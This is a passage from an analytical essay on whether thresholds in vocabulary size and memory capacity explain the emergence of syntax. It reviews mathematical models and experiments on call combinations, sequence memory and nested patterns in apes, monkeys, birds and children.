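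When R is large, a share of about 1/R of the community doesn't know a given word. So about pn²/(bq) don't know a given whole-event signal. For a two-word sentence, 2n/(b × qs) don't know the noun and the same share don't know the verb. About a quarter of this total is double counting, because people who have had little time to learn often lack both words. That leaves 3n/(b × qs) who can't use the sentence. Nouns and verbs do better if this share is the smaller one, which means

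n > 3q/(p × qs).

Syntax has an advantage only when np, the average number of relevant events in which each object or action takes part, exceeds 3, or slightly more because qs is below q. The number of learning occasions no longer affects the condition. If every object goes with only one action, syntax never has an advantage, however many objects there are.

For example, if 30% of the events are relevant and q is 1.2 times qs, the threshold is n = 12. The table uses 10,000 learning occasions and q = 0.2.

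| Objects (and as many actions) | Relevant messages | Nouns and verbs needed | People who know a given whole-event signal | People who know both words of a given sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 12 | 43 | 24 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 120 | 40 | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| 50 | 750 | 100 | 62.5% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 200 | 0% | 82.4% |

With ten objects, 20 words could replace 30 signals and selection would still favour the signals, because a listener who lacks either word misses the message. With 100 objects, the whole-event signals all have R below 1 and die out. (A community could still keep some of them by dropping the rest.)

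The difference between the two systems changes sign at the threshold, but it doesn't jump. At n = 12 they are equally good, and at n = 13 nouns and verbs are better by a fraction of a percentage point. Over many generations a small advantage could lead one system to replace the other, so crossing the threshold could have large effects even if no one's ability to communicate changes much at that point.

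In the version of the formula for unequal numbers of objects and actions, syntax never has an advantage when there are only two actions, however many objects there are. For example, 100 nouns and two verbs can express 200 messages with only 102 words, but syntax still has no advantage over a separate word for each message.

For these results, Plotkin and Nowak assume that all nouns are equally common, as are all verbs, which they call somewhat rough. They also assume that people agree on what the words mean, hear them correctly, learn them one at a time and already divide events into objects and actions in their minds. They think this last assumption is probably true of many animals without syntax. I think the comparison itself is the most serious gap, in my reading of the mathematics.

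The model compares two finished systems but doesn't show how one would turn into the other. Nobody would have understood the first animal to split a message into parts.

### Call combinations in chimpanzees and bonobos

In *Utterance evolution*, Crockford, Wittig and Girard-Buttoz (2026) reduce these models to two conditions. A general system of combined signals is likely to emerge when there are many more messages to convey than single signals and each signal can be reused in many combinations. Most animals seem to fall well short of such a system. Researchers who examine whole repertoires typically find that at most 30% of a species' utterances are sequences, and for most species they have reported only a few two-call combinations, mainly in alarm situations.

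Chimpanzees combine calls much more. They have 12 main call types, and about a third of adults' utterances are sequences. Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, recorded 4,323 utterances from 53 wild chimpanzees in the Taï National Park in Ivory Coast. They classified what was happening at each call into 22 kinds of event, such as feeding, travelling or building a nest. They then measured how much the events that accompanied a combination differed from those that accompanied its parts, for 16 two-call combinations each recorded from at least ten animals.

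Some combinations had a new use. Chimpanzees gave the "hoo" mostly while feeding or travelling and the "pant" when approaching, playing or being friendly, but they gave "hoo" followed by "pant" overwhelmingly while nesting, when they rarely gave any single call. Other combinations narrowed the use of one part. Chimpanzees gave a "panted hoo" on its own during many events, but they gave it with a scream mainly when travelling or when groups met. A third kind seemed to combine the uses of both parts, though the evidence for this was less clear. The order of the calls sometimes mattered too. Crockford and colleagues count clear shifts in meaning in 11 of the 16 combinations.

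Only some of these combinations are syntax in Nowak's sense. A listener can't work out "nest" from "hoo" and "pant", and so has to learn the pair as a whole. Such a pair avoids the error limit, as a word made of sounds does, but only combinations whose meaning follows from their parts reduce the number of signals to learn.

The bonobo evidence is in dispute. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for nontrivial compositionality, in which one call modifies the meaning of the other instead of the two meanings simply adding up. They described each call by up to 336 features of the situation and mapped the calls statistically, so that calls used in similar situations lie close together. In one of their examples, a "high hoot" (roughly "pay attention to me") and a "low hoot" ("I am excited") together mean something like "pay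 attention to me, I am in distress". Surbeck and Townsend concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, that human ancestors were already combining meanings extensively at least 7 million years ago.

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, reanalysed the data and found no significant evidence for any of this. They first ran the published method on random features unrelated to the calls. They still got at least one significant relationship in 34.5% of 10,000 simulations, and in 84.3% when they kept the gaps in the original data. A sound test would give this result about 5% of the time. Then they shuffled the call labels 10,000 times, redrawing the map each time. In 26% of the shuffles, the call types were at least as well separated as in the real data.

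That is a strong objection to the method, but it doesn't show that bonobos lack compositional calls. The shuffling test covers all 26 call types at once, including the seven single calls. Taken at face value, its result means the data can't even show that bonobos use different single calls in different situations, which would be surprising. There may be too little data, with only 5 to 18 recordings of each combination.

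Both ape studies also infer meaning from the situation in which an animal calls. An expert told Science Media Centre Spain that the bonobo researchers have no direct information about what the calls mean to bonobos. Playback experiments provide more direct evidence by testing how listeners react. In one described by The New York Times (2025), chimpanzees that heard an "alarm-huu" or a "waa-bark" alone glanced over for a few seconds, while some that heard the two together leapt into a tree, as apes do when snakes are nearby. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) reports that pied babblers, a southern African bird, also react more strongly to an alert call combined with a recruitment call than their reactions to each call alone would suggest.

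Small repertoires of whole signals fit the models well. Chimpanzees fit less well, because they combine calls constantly, but no one has shown that any animal puts three or more meanings into one utterance. The formula covers only two complete systems, not a mixture of whole signals, fixed pairs and a few transparent combinations. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzee system is transitional. This is compatible with the models, but many other findings would be too, since nobody has counted the relevant messages in a chimpanzee's life or calculated np for its calls.

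Something other than the number of messages may also hold chimpanzees back. Crockford and colleagues suggest that too few calls may be under voluntary control, that the animals may have little to say about the past or future, or that they may be unable to build hierarchical structures. Limited memory for longer utterances may also be an obstacle. If one of these is what prevents syntax, a chimpanzee community could pass the syntax threshold and still not develop it.

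### Innovation by combination

New things can also become parts of further new things. Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Stuart Kauffman (2020), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, modelled this for tools, ideas and techniques. If M is the number of items at time t, the basic equation is

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i),

where the sum runs over combinations of every size i. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that such a combination produces something new. This chance falls as combinations get larger. If it falls by a constant factor, so that αᵢ = αⁱ, the sum simplifies to (1 + α)^M − 1. Steel and colleagues studied a random version in continuous time, in which items appear one by one and can also go extinct.

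The number of items therefore stays nearly flat for a long time, then explodes. With α = 0.01, ten items at the start and no extinction, it takes on average 195 units of time to reach 100 items, another 32 to reach 200, and 15 more to reach 1,000. After that, the number becomes infinite in less than a hundredth of a unit.

The same processes operate before and after the takeoff. At first, nearly all new items come from modifying single existing ones, which gives ordinary growth of about 1% per unit of time. Pairs and larger combinations contribute little until M approaches 1/α, or 100 items, and then they soon dominate. In this version, any starting number eventually leads to an explosion.

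If 2% of items go extinct per unit of time, losses and gains balance at about 127 items. Below that number the collection tends to shrink, and above it the collection tends to grow explosively. If two societies follow the same rules, one with 110 techniques will probably lose them over time, while one with 145 will probably gain many more.

### Where the threshold comes from

Exponential growth has no built-in threshold. If a vocabulary doubles with every two added sounds, it keeps doubling at that rate whether it has ten sounds or a hundred, and its curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary chart, the point where the curve seems to take off depends on the range of the vertical axis.

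A threshold appears when the growth has to meet a fixed need or outweigh a fixed disadvantage. If a community needs 50 messages, seven nouns and seven verbs are too few because they make only 49, but eight of each are enough. In the syntax model, the disadvantage is that sentences require two words, each slightly harder to learn. In the innovation model, it is the steady loss of items. Steel and colleagues' equation without losses is a partial exception, because the number of items grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a definite time. But that time depends on where the process starts, and no particular number of items triggers it.

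More possible combinations also mean more to search through. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. In the equation, each combination has its own chance of success in each unit of time, as if all were being tried at once. Suppose instead that a society can test 1,000 combinations per unit of time and that one in 10,000 works. It then gains one new item every ten units, whether it has 100 items or 100,000, so the number of items grows steadily instead of exploding.

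A young chimpanzee faces a similar problem, because it has to learn which call sequences its community uses and when, and twelve calls make 144 ordered pairs, 1,728 triples and 20,736 sequences of four. Crockford and colleagues report that chimpanzees' vocal repertoires roughly triple over the first ten years of life, from mostly single calls to a wide range of sequences. Sooty mangabeys, monkeys that commonly use only three sequences, show no such growth, and their infants' sequences are already as long and varied as adults'.

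## Memory capacity and the rules a learner can find

Chimpanzees with plenty to say might still fail to develop syntax if they couldn't remember long utterances. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, make the much broader claim that a general increase in information capacity was enough to produce everything distinctive about human thought. They use "information capacity" to mean the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

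Many rival theories single out one ability that evolved only in humans, such as understanding other minds, comparing relations, or placing one sentence inside another. Cantlon and Piantadosi call these "silver bullet" theories. They object that a silver bullet for language would not explain mathematics or toolmaking, and that researchers tend to nominate whatever they study themselves. Humans also do better than other primates at simple memory and learning tasks that need none of the proposed abilities. Human embryos go on producing cortical neurons for longer than those of other primates, so evolution may only have had to adjust a quantity rather than add a new kind of circuit.

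The theory predicts that other species will partly succeed at tasks once thought uniquely human, that species will differ measurably in basic memory and learning, and that small increases in capacity will sometimes produce new kinds of abilities. Only the last prediction concerns a threshold, because the first two would also hold if every ability improved in step with capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite children's development and the growth of neural networks in support of the threshold, but their most precise arguments are about short sequences and computing theory.

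### Why four items

Suppose a learner can hold three items at a time and sees the sequence ABAB. After AB, nothing has repeated. After ABA, the A has repeated, but the next item might be B, A or something new, or the sequence might already be complete as a mirror pattern. The second AB isn't complete until the fourth item, and by then the learner has lost the first A and holds only BAB.

Nested patterns raise the same problem. Repeating a pair gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB, while putting one pair inside another gives AB, AABB, AAABBB, and so on. Both sets contain AB and neither contains a three-letter sequence, so they first differ at length four. Analogies also have four terms, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

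A learner may not need to hold all four items at once, although the counting is correct. If it notices only that B follows A and A follows B, it can continue ABABAB forever while remembering a single item. It would lack the idea of repeating AB as a unit, but an experimenter could easily conclude that it had that idea. In the nested case, the second item is enough to rule out repetition of AB, because no such repetition begins with AA.

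### A rule has to be shorter than its data

Cantlon and Piantadosi support the argument with a computer model of an ideal learner, which searches for a short program that produces the sequence it has seen. It builds programs from a few operations, such as "pair", which joins two pieces, and "repeat". For ABBABBABB it can find repeat(pair(A, pair(B, B)), 3), which joins two Bs, puts an A in front and produces the result three times. If no program is shorter than the sequence, the learner does best to memorise it, and then has no rule to extend to longer sequences. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible sequence with its shortest program. Very short sequences generally had no shorter program, and shorter programs first appeared for sequences of about four or five items.

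A rough count shows why such a minimum exists. The table compares two ways to measure a program. One counts every letter, number and operation as one part, and the other leaves out the operations.

| Sequence | Letters | Program, counting operations | Program, not counting operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AAA | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AAAA | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ABAB | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| ABABAB | 6 | 5 | 3 |
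| ABBABBABB | 9 | 7 | 4 |

If operations count towards the memory used, the first saving comes at AAAA, and ABAB takes less memory to store as it is. If they don't, savings begin at AAA, and ABAB is worth describing as a repetition. Like the syntax threshold, this one exists because there is a fixed overhead, here the memory needed to state the rule, while the saving grows with the length of the data.

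The minimum therefore depends on the operations and their costs. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) proposed a language with operations for staying on the same item, switching to the other one, and repeating. They set the costs so that savings begin at two items, with AA simpler as a repetition than as two separate As. In five experiments, the length of a sequence's shortest description in this language predicted how complex people found the sequence and how well they noticed a wrong item in it. People's knowledge of which item usually follows which explained part of the results, but adding the language improved the fit.

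The choice of programming language hardly matters for very long sequences, because a program that translates one general-purpose language into another has a fixed length. But the translator would be far longer than a sequence of four letters, so the choice can matter for sequences that short.

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, describe a fuller version of this kind of learner. It weighs each program by how simple it is and how well it accounts for the examples. From examples alone, it learned many of the 56 sets of strings they tested it on, including the nested set AB, AABB, AAABBB, and so on. For that set, it found a program that writes an A and a B and, two times out of three, calls itself to put another pair between them.

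Critics objected that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, answered that the model could not generalise as it does without inferring a structured process. The nested program supports their answer, because its chain of calls has the form [A [A B] B]. But from the start the learner could write programs that call themselves, and some silver-bullet theorists think an ability of this kind is what other animals lack.

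A learner that weighs programs also shifts gradually from memorising to using a rule, even though the rule becomes the shorter description at one particular length. If each part that a rule saves doubles the odds in its favour, and the count includes operations, the learner gives "repeat A" a probability of 33% after AA, 50% after AAA, 67% after AAAA and 89% after AAAAAA.

### Regular languages and nesting

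In computing theory, a language is a set of strings of symbols. It is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it, however long the strings get. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) gives the example of a computer search for all file names ending in ".wav". The repetitions of AB are regular too, because the machine only has to keep track of which letter should come next.

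The nested set is not regular, because the machine's state must record how many As it has read when the Bs begin. A machine with 100 states cannot have a different state for each of the 101 counts from zero to 100, so two counts, say 40 and 60, must leave it in the same state. If it accepts 40 As followed by 40 Bs, it will also wrongly accept 60 As followed by 40 Bs.

English sentences can be nested inside one another. In "The mouse the cat chased died", "cat" goes with "chased" and "mouse" goes with "died". Adding another layer gives "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased died". If speakers could add layers without limit, English would not be a regular language. But people find deeply nested sentences extremely hard to understand, and *Superregular grammars do not provide additional explanatory power* reports that collections of real language contain at most three noun–verb pairs nested in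 this way.

Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis showed in 1965 that a machine recognises only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of the input. The machine can reread its input any number of times, and only its working storage counts as memory. With logarithms to base 2, log log n is about 3.3 for an input of a thousand symbols and 4.3 for a million. Pighizzini (2015), in *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition*, notes that a machine that reads its input only once, as a listener hears speech, needs memory that grows as log n to go beyond regular languages. Log n is about 10 for a thousand symbols and 20 for a million.

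This is a threshold because memory that grows more slowly than log log n is no better for this purpose than fixed memory. Crossing it does not let a machine recognize every other pattern, though. In *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL*, Bhardwaj (2026) considers a machine that must accept a row of identical marks only if the number of marks is a power of two. Ordinary machines need memory of order log n for this. Memory of order log log n is enough if the machine can also use about log n of space that already holds other data, provided it restores that data afterwards. The kind of memory can therefore matter as well as the amount of blank workspace.

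Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite the space hierarchy theorem, which covers larger memories. Broadly, if one memory limit grows faster with the input than another, machines with the faster-growing limit can solve some problems that machines with the other cannot. For example, some problems need more than order n of memory but no more than order n², where n is the length of the input. The proof constructs such a problem by taking any machine with the smaller memory, running it on a description of itself, and reversing its answer. No machine with the smaller memory can solve this problem, because it would have to contradict itself when given its own description. A machine with the larger memory has room to run the simulation and reverse the result.

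### From machines to minds

The log log n result doesn't support Cantlon and Piantadosi's conclusion that species with comparatively little memory can handle only the simplest string patterns. The theorem concerns how memory grows with the input, and a brain's memory capacity doesn't grow with the length of a sentence. A learner with any fixed amount of memory can recognize only regular languages, whether that memory holds three items or a billion bits, which is one estimate for humans. Humans and chimpanzees are therefore on the same side of the threshold. Like a phase transition, the threshold is sharp only in a system of unlimited size.

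Regular patterns can be complex. Any finite list is regular, and Fitch and Friederici point out that this includes the Manhattan phone book, which nobody could memorise. A commentary on *Developmental Constraints on Learning Artificial Grammars* criticises that paper for treating all regular languages as equally complex, when they form a hierarchy of their own. Two species could differ greatly in the patterns they learn even if both learn only regular ones.

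The space hierarchy theorem describes an endless series of memory increases that each make new problems solvable, but none of them marks the difference between apes and humans. The problems in its proof have no obvious connection to grammar or analogy. The usual form of the theorem also ignores constant factors, because a machine with a larger alphabet can pack two symbols into one. Cantlon and Piantadosi think evolution "doubled" human information capacity, but the theorem in this form treats a memory and one twice its size as equivalent.

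Calculations that assume a fixed memory are more relevant to minds. To recognise AB, AABB and so on up to N pairs in one reading, a machine needs 2N + 2 states. Three bits of memory provide eight states, enough for three pairs. Four bits are enough for seven pairs, and five bits for fifteen. Each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum number of pairs, and there is no threshold at four items.

Sentences require more than counting, because the pairs differ and a listener has to remember each noun until its verb arrives. "The mouse the cat chased died" has four words to match, but a listener who already knows the rule never holds more than two of them at once, because "chased" completes the cat's part of the sentence before "died" arrives. With room for only one noun, that listener would forget "mouse" before reaching "died". The memory threshold for understanding this sentence is therefore two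 nouns for someone who knows the rule, and each further nested clause requires room for one more.

Fitch and Friederici recommend models with a stack of limited depth. A stack is a memory in which only the most recently added item is available, like the top tray in a pile. Like people, such a model can handle a long gap between one noun and its verb but fails when several nested clauses are unfinished at once.

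### Chunks change the count

The number of items also depends on what the learner treats as one item. *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression* gives the example of 1984527. Someone who recognises a year in it can hold the seven digits as four chunks: 1984, 5, 2 and 7. According to *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices but are no better with random ones. The masters hold about as many chunks as novices, but each chunk contains more pieces.

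A learner that already knows AB as a unit needs only two slots for ABAB, and it could have learned the unit earlier from pairs alone. It can also use the unit to hold AABB in three slots, as A, AB, B. Planton and colleagues used sequences of up to 16 items, far more than anyone can hold in memory when the items are unrelated. They presented each sequence repeatedly before testing whether participants could detect violations, so participants could build up a description over several hearings or viewings. The argument about a single pass through ABAB doesn't account for this.

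However, chunking may not always free space in memory. If it does, people who recognise two words in a list as a familiar pair should also remember the other words better. In *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recognition experiments with two-word chunks strongly favoured a different explanation, that long-term knowledge helps people reconstruct a faded memory of the pair itself. This would improve their memory of the other words little, if at all.

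A narrower version of the capacity theory survives these objections. If two ideal learners have the same operations, chunks and chances to revisit the data, the one with more memory can find every rule the other can, and one extra slot may let it find a new kind of rule. Four slots may be the minimum for some rules and learners, but that minimum is not mathematically necessary for all of them. The program-learning argument also assumes that the learner already has the operations, so an animal that fails to learn a rule may lack either the memory or the operation.

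Testing the theory would require a measure of capacity that does not depend on what the learner already knows. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that recoding makes it difficult to compare species, and they think learning symbols itself increases capacity. More memory also may not always help learning. Lotem, Kolodny, Halpern and colleagues (2016) suggest that a limit on working memory may have evolved because it helps learners acquire language.

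## Sequences and nested patterns in apes, monkeys, crows and children

Sequence length alone can't explain where animals fail. If they simply had less room in memory than humans, they should manage short sequences and fail at longer ones. But in experiments, many animals have trouble with just two items, such as a red light followed by a green one, while monkeys and crows have produced nested patterns of four and even six symbols.

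### Learning the order of two lights

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking after the sequence AB but not after AA, BA or BB. They included only experiments in which the animals could easily tell the single stimuli apart and already did well on the procedure with one stimulus at a time. Rats learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials, but can need thousands to distinguish two sequences. Humans learned the same tasks many times faster.

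| Task | Animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| AB against AA, BA and BB | Pigeons: 85% correct after 1,000 trials per sequence | Over 95% within 25 trials per sequence |
| Sequences of birdsong syllables | Two finch species: 80–90% after 300–800 | 90–98% after 6–8 |
| Sequences of tones | Macaques: 70% after 400 | 90% after 30 |

Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals keep no record of order. In their model, each stimulus leaves a trace, a single number m. This number grows towards 1 at a rate proportional to 1 − m while the stimulus is present, and fades at a rate proportional to m while it is absent. The animal judges the sequence by how strong the traces are at the end. Suppose a trace rises four-fifths of the way to 1 while its light is on, and halves while the other light is on.

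| Sequence | Trace of A at the end | Trace of B at the end | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

A smaller distance should make a sequence harder to tell from AB. Pigeons and dogs do find BB the hardest to tell from AB and AA the easiest. A memory that recorded each position separately would not explain this, because AA and BB each differ from AB in one position. The model also predicts that a long first stimulus makes order harder to learn, because the trace of that stimulus is still strong when the sequence ends. In one experiment, pigeons reached about 50% correct after 7,000 trials when the stimuli had equal durations, but only 25% after 9,000 trials when the first lasted eight times as long as the second. Guessing would have given 16%.

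Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The researchers fitted up to five numbers separately to each experiment, which makes this accuracy less impressive. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026) point out in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* that the researchers also didn't test whether a model of rule learning or position learning would fit as well.

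If the trace model is right, it is a problem for the theory that humans differ from other animals in general information capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi predict measurable differences between species in basic learning, but the meta-analysis found no significant difference in how fast species learned sequences, although the variety of the experiments may have hidden one. Two items should also fit in the memory of any of these species.

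Recording order may take more memory, though. With ten possible stimuli, a trace memory needs ten numbers, however long the sequence is. A memory that records each position separately needs ten numbers per position, or 50 for a sequence of five. Extra capacity could therefore allow a new kind of record, but nobody has shown that this happened in human evolution.

Tracking order also has a drawback, because it gives an animal more situations to learn about. An animal that distinguishes n stimuli and remembers the last d of them in order has nᵈ possible situations, as Lind and Jon-And (2025) explain in *Sequences and animal intelligence*. With ten stimuli, that is 10 situations if it remembers one item and 1,000 if it remembers three. An animal with a short life may do better to ignore most of the order, even if its brain has room to store it.

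### Bonobos, one chimpanzee and 239 children

The meta-analysis included no great apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. A touchscreen showed one of two colours, A or B, for a second and then, after a short gap, showed the same colour or the other one. The bonobos had to press the left button after AB and the right button after AA, BA or BB. After an average of 2,370 trials, they scored between 46% and 52% on the four sequences over the last 120 trials, no better than guessing. Five students reached about 80% after 22 trials.

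Over all trials, one bonobo, Kanzi, scored 61 to 63% on every sequence, but he could have done this without noticing the order. After each mistake, the computer repeated the same sequence until the animal got it right, and the researchers counted these repeats. An animal that guessed at first and switched buttons after every error would get two answers right in every three trials on average, or 67%.

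Two of the bonobos also had trouble remembering a single colour. They chose the matching colour 85% and 88% of the time with no delay, about 72% after two seconds, and little better than half the time after ten. Lind and colleagues also tried to test the trace model directly, by showing two pictures for different lengths of time and recording which one the bonobos picked. Both bonobos picked the more recent picture about three times in four, and the durations made no clear difference, so the researchers called this test uninformative.

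Animals might also fail because they don't realise that order matters. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, used a version of the task in which order had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped two things into an opaque tube, one after the other. If a ball of paper towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling through. If the reward went in first, it was lost. The participant then chose between the tube and a box with a less valuable reward. In the comparison version, a correct choice of the tube brought a reward from a separate box, so the order was just as informative but did not cause the outcome.

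Three chimpanzees completed 300 test trials of the causal version. None passed within those trials, but one, Masindi, passed after 324. No chimpanzee completed the test in the arbitrary version, so Masindi's success alone can't show that the causal link helped. The human results are clearer. The 239 children, aged 3 to 11, got 78% right in the causal version and 52% in the arbitrary one, while adults got 81% and 69%. The causal link made no clear difference to the 3-year-olds, who got little more than half right in both versions, or to the 11-year-olds, who did well in both.

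A nine-year-old who guesses on the arbitrary version can still tell "the dog bit the cat" from "the cat bit the dog". So failing this kind of task doesn't prove that a learner has no memory for order. But the children had only 12 test trials, while the bonobos had about 200 times as many to discover the rule. Reindl and colleagues conclude that a large gap remains between apes and humans, though earlier studies probably overestimated it.

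### How many items can an ape hold?

In the best-known test of ape memory, by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007), a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to beat university students. Ayumu had learned to touch numerals in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu then touched the squares in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the students.

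But Ayumu had practised for much longer. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people who practised could match his accuracy, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students who did substantially better. Ayumu's score still suggests that an ape can briefly remember the positions of about five objects. As Lind and colleagues note, it is little evidence of how apes remember events in time, because all the numerals appear at once.

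A tapping test, in which participants touch spots in the order they lit up, comes closer. Joël Fagot and Carlo De Lillo (2011) gave such a test to baboons and humans, and the humans could reproduce longer sequences. The baboons' performance still suggests some memory for order, but fading memory traces might be enough here too, since an animal could start with the spot whose trace is weakest.

The anthropologist Dwight Read (2008) estimated that chimpanzees can work with only two or three concepts at a time. His main evidence was nut cracking, in which a chimpanzee must coordinate a nut, a hammer stone and an anvil stone. Around a quarter of the chimpanzees in a well-studied wild community never learn it. Read inferred that most chimpanzees can handle three things at once and some only two. He argued that recursive thinking, which applies an operation to its own results, requires handling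 more than three.

The inference is weak, because a chimpanzee may fail to crack nuts for other reasons, such as too little practice when young. Ayumu's five positions also seem to contradict it, though a set of positions seen in one glance may count as a single picture. The usual comparison with a human span of about seven also exaggerates the gap. People reach seven partly by rehearsing and by grouping items into chunks, and Nelson Cowan (2001) put the limit without such help at about four. If both low estimates are right, apes and humans differ by only one or two items. The difference would then be almost exactly where the four-item argument requires it, but the two estimates come from methods too different to support such a precise comparison.

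The limit also appears in language training. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) compared Kanzi, the bonobo in the later colour test, with Alia, the daughter of one of his caregivers. Both grew up using the same keyboard of symbols. During the study, Alia's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 words, while Kanzi's stayed near 1.15. If Kanzi never used more than two symbols at a time, about 85% of his utterances were a single symbol.

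A memory threshold could produce this contrast, with one learner improving rapidly and the other hardly at all, but so could the fact that Alia could speak while Kanzi had to point or press keys. When the researchers asked both to carry out 660 spoken requests, Kanzi got about 72% right and Alia 66%. Many such requests are easy to work out from the main words alone, so Kanzi's success need not involve much memory for order. It does show that short utterances are a poor measure of how much an ape understands.

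### Why birdsong is not enough

Songbirds are an obvious problem for any theory that links memory for sequences with language, because young birds memorise an adult's song and later match their own singing to it, but never develop grammar or mathematics. Ghirlanda and colleagues exclude song from their general claim because it probably depends on special adaptations.

Budgerigars, parrots that keep learning new sounds throughout life, provide a test of this answer. In 2016, Michelle Spierings and Carel ten Cate trained budgerigars to distinguish sound patterns like ABA from patterns like AAB. Five of six birds then applied the distinction to new sounds. The trace model can't easily explain that, since new sounds have no trained traces. Lind and Jon-And object that the birds were rewarded for correct answers during this test and could have learned from that. But according to Watanabe and Tsuji,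 the birds already did better than chance when they first heard the new sequences.

Watanabe and Tsuji repeated the design with pictures. Two of four budgerigars failed the basic training despite more than 10,000 trials, and a third failed when the researchers added new pictures. The fourth finished the training but couldn't apply the pattern to unfamiliar pictures. Eight of ten students learned the task, in 28.5 trials on average, and transferred it perfectly.

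So budgerigars' skill with sequences may be tied to sound, although the experiments differed in other ways too, and four birds is a small sample. If the skill is tied to sound, songbirds don't refute the capacity theory, which is about information that different parts of the mind can share. A large memory used only for song would add little to that shared capacity. But this defence also makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can set aside any impressive animal memory as specialised.

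### Brackets inside brackets

Telling two orders apart doesn't require nesting. *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) tested nesting with brackets, which come in natural pairs. Participants learned to touch the symbols on a screen in the orders { } and { [ ] }. Then the round and square brackets appeared together for the first time, in random places, and any order earned a reward.

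Four symbols can go in 24 orders, and only two of them, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], are nested. Random touching would therefore produce a nested order about 8% of the time. A participant who had learned only that opening brackets go before closing ones would produce crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] as often as nested ones.

Adults chose a nested order 60 to 90% of the time, and children aged three to five about 40% of the time, according to Live Science's *Crows outthink monkeys, can grasp recursive patterns*. The adults included members of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, so the ability does not depend on growing up in an industrial society. Rhesus monkeys at first produced nested and crossed orders about equally often, but favoured nested ones after training on two more lists.

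In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues repeated the test with two carrion crows and then extended it to three pairs of brackets. In the "swap" trials, the crows saw the trained lists with one pair replaced by the pair from the same position in the other list. In the "joint" trials, two pairs from the same position appeared together, so their trained positions conflicted. The last column of the table shows how often a crow would produce a nested order if it always pecked the closing brackets last and otherwise pecked at random.

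| Test | Nested orders | Random pecking | Closing brackets last, otherwise random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, first experiment | 38% (80 of 212) | 8% | 50% |
| Two pairs, second experiment | 73% (184 of 253) | 8% | 50% |
| Three pairs, swap trials | 65% (313 of 482) | 0.8% | 17% |
| Three pairs, joint trials | 31% (266 of 863) | 0.8% | 17% |

The crows did about as well as the children in the first experiment. Their 38% is below the 50% in the last column because about a third of their responses followed no clear pattern. Nested orders still outnumbered crossed ones by 80 to 38. The score rose to 73% in the second experiment, but in that experiment's training, one pair had always been on the outside and the other on the inside.

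Arnaud Rey, a psychologist at the French National Center for Scientific Research, told Scientific American that simple association could explain the results. In both this study and the 2020 one, the closing brackets had a border, so an animal could learn to leave bordered symbols until last. Rey and Joël Fagot then worked out the remaining steps, which Lind and Jon-And retell. Suppose a crow has pecked ( and then [. It has often pecked ] straight after [ in training, so it pecks ] next, and then ), the only symbol left. The crow has produced ( [ ] ) without representing one pair as inside another.

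Liao and colleagues tested three pairs partly to rule out such explanations. They concede that swap trials can be solved by remembering the position of each symbol. Their best evidence comes from the joint trials. They argue that in some of these trials none of the pairs had been innermost in training, so the crow had no learned link from an opening bracket directly to its closing partner. That is true of the three-pair lists, but both middle pairs in those lists had been innermost in the earlier two-pair experiments, where the same crows had learned to peck each opening bracket and its partner in succession. Leftover associations could therefore have helped in those trials too.

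It is unclear how much of the 31% such habits explain, because nobody has trained a simple associative model on the crows' full history and compared its errors with theirs. The crows might have grasped nesting, but the experiments don't establish it. Noam Chomsky, the linguist most closely associated with the claim that recursion is uniquely human, isn't convinced by either bracket study, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

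### Does memory explain the nesting?

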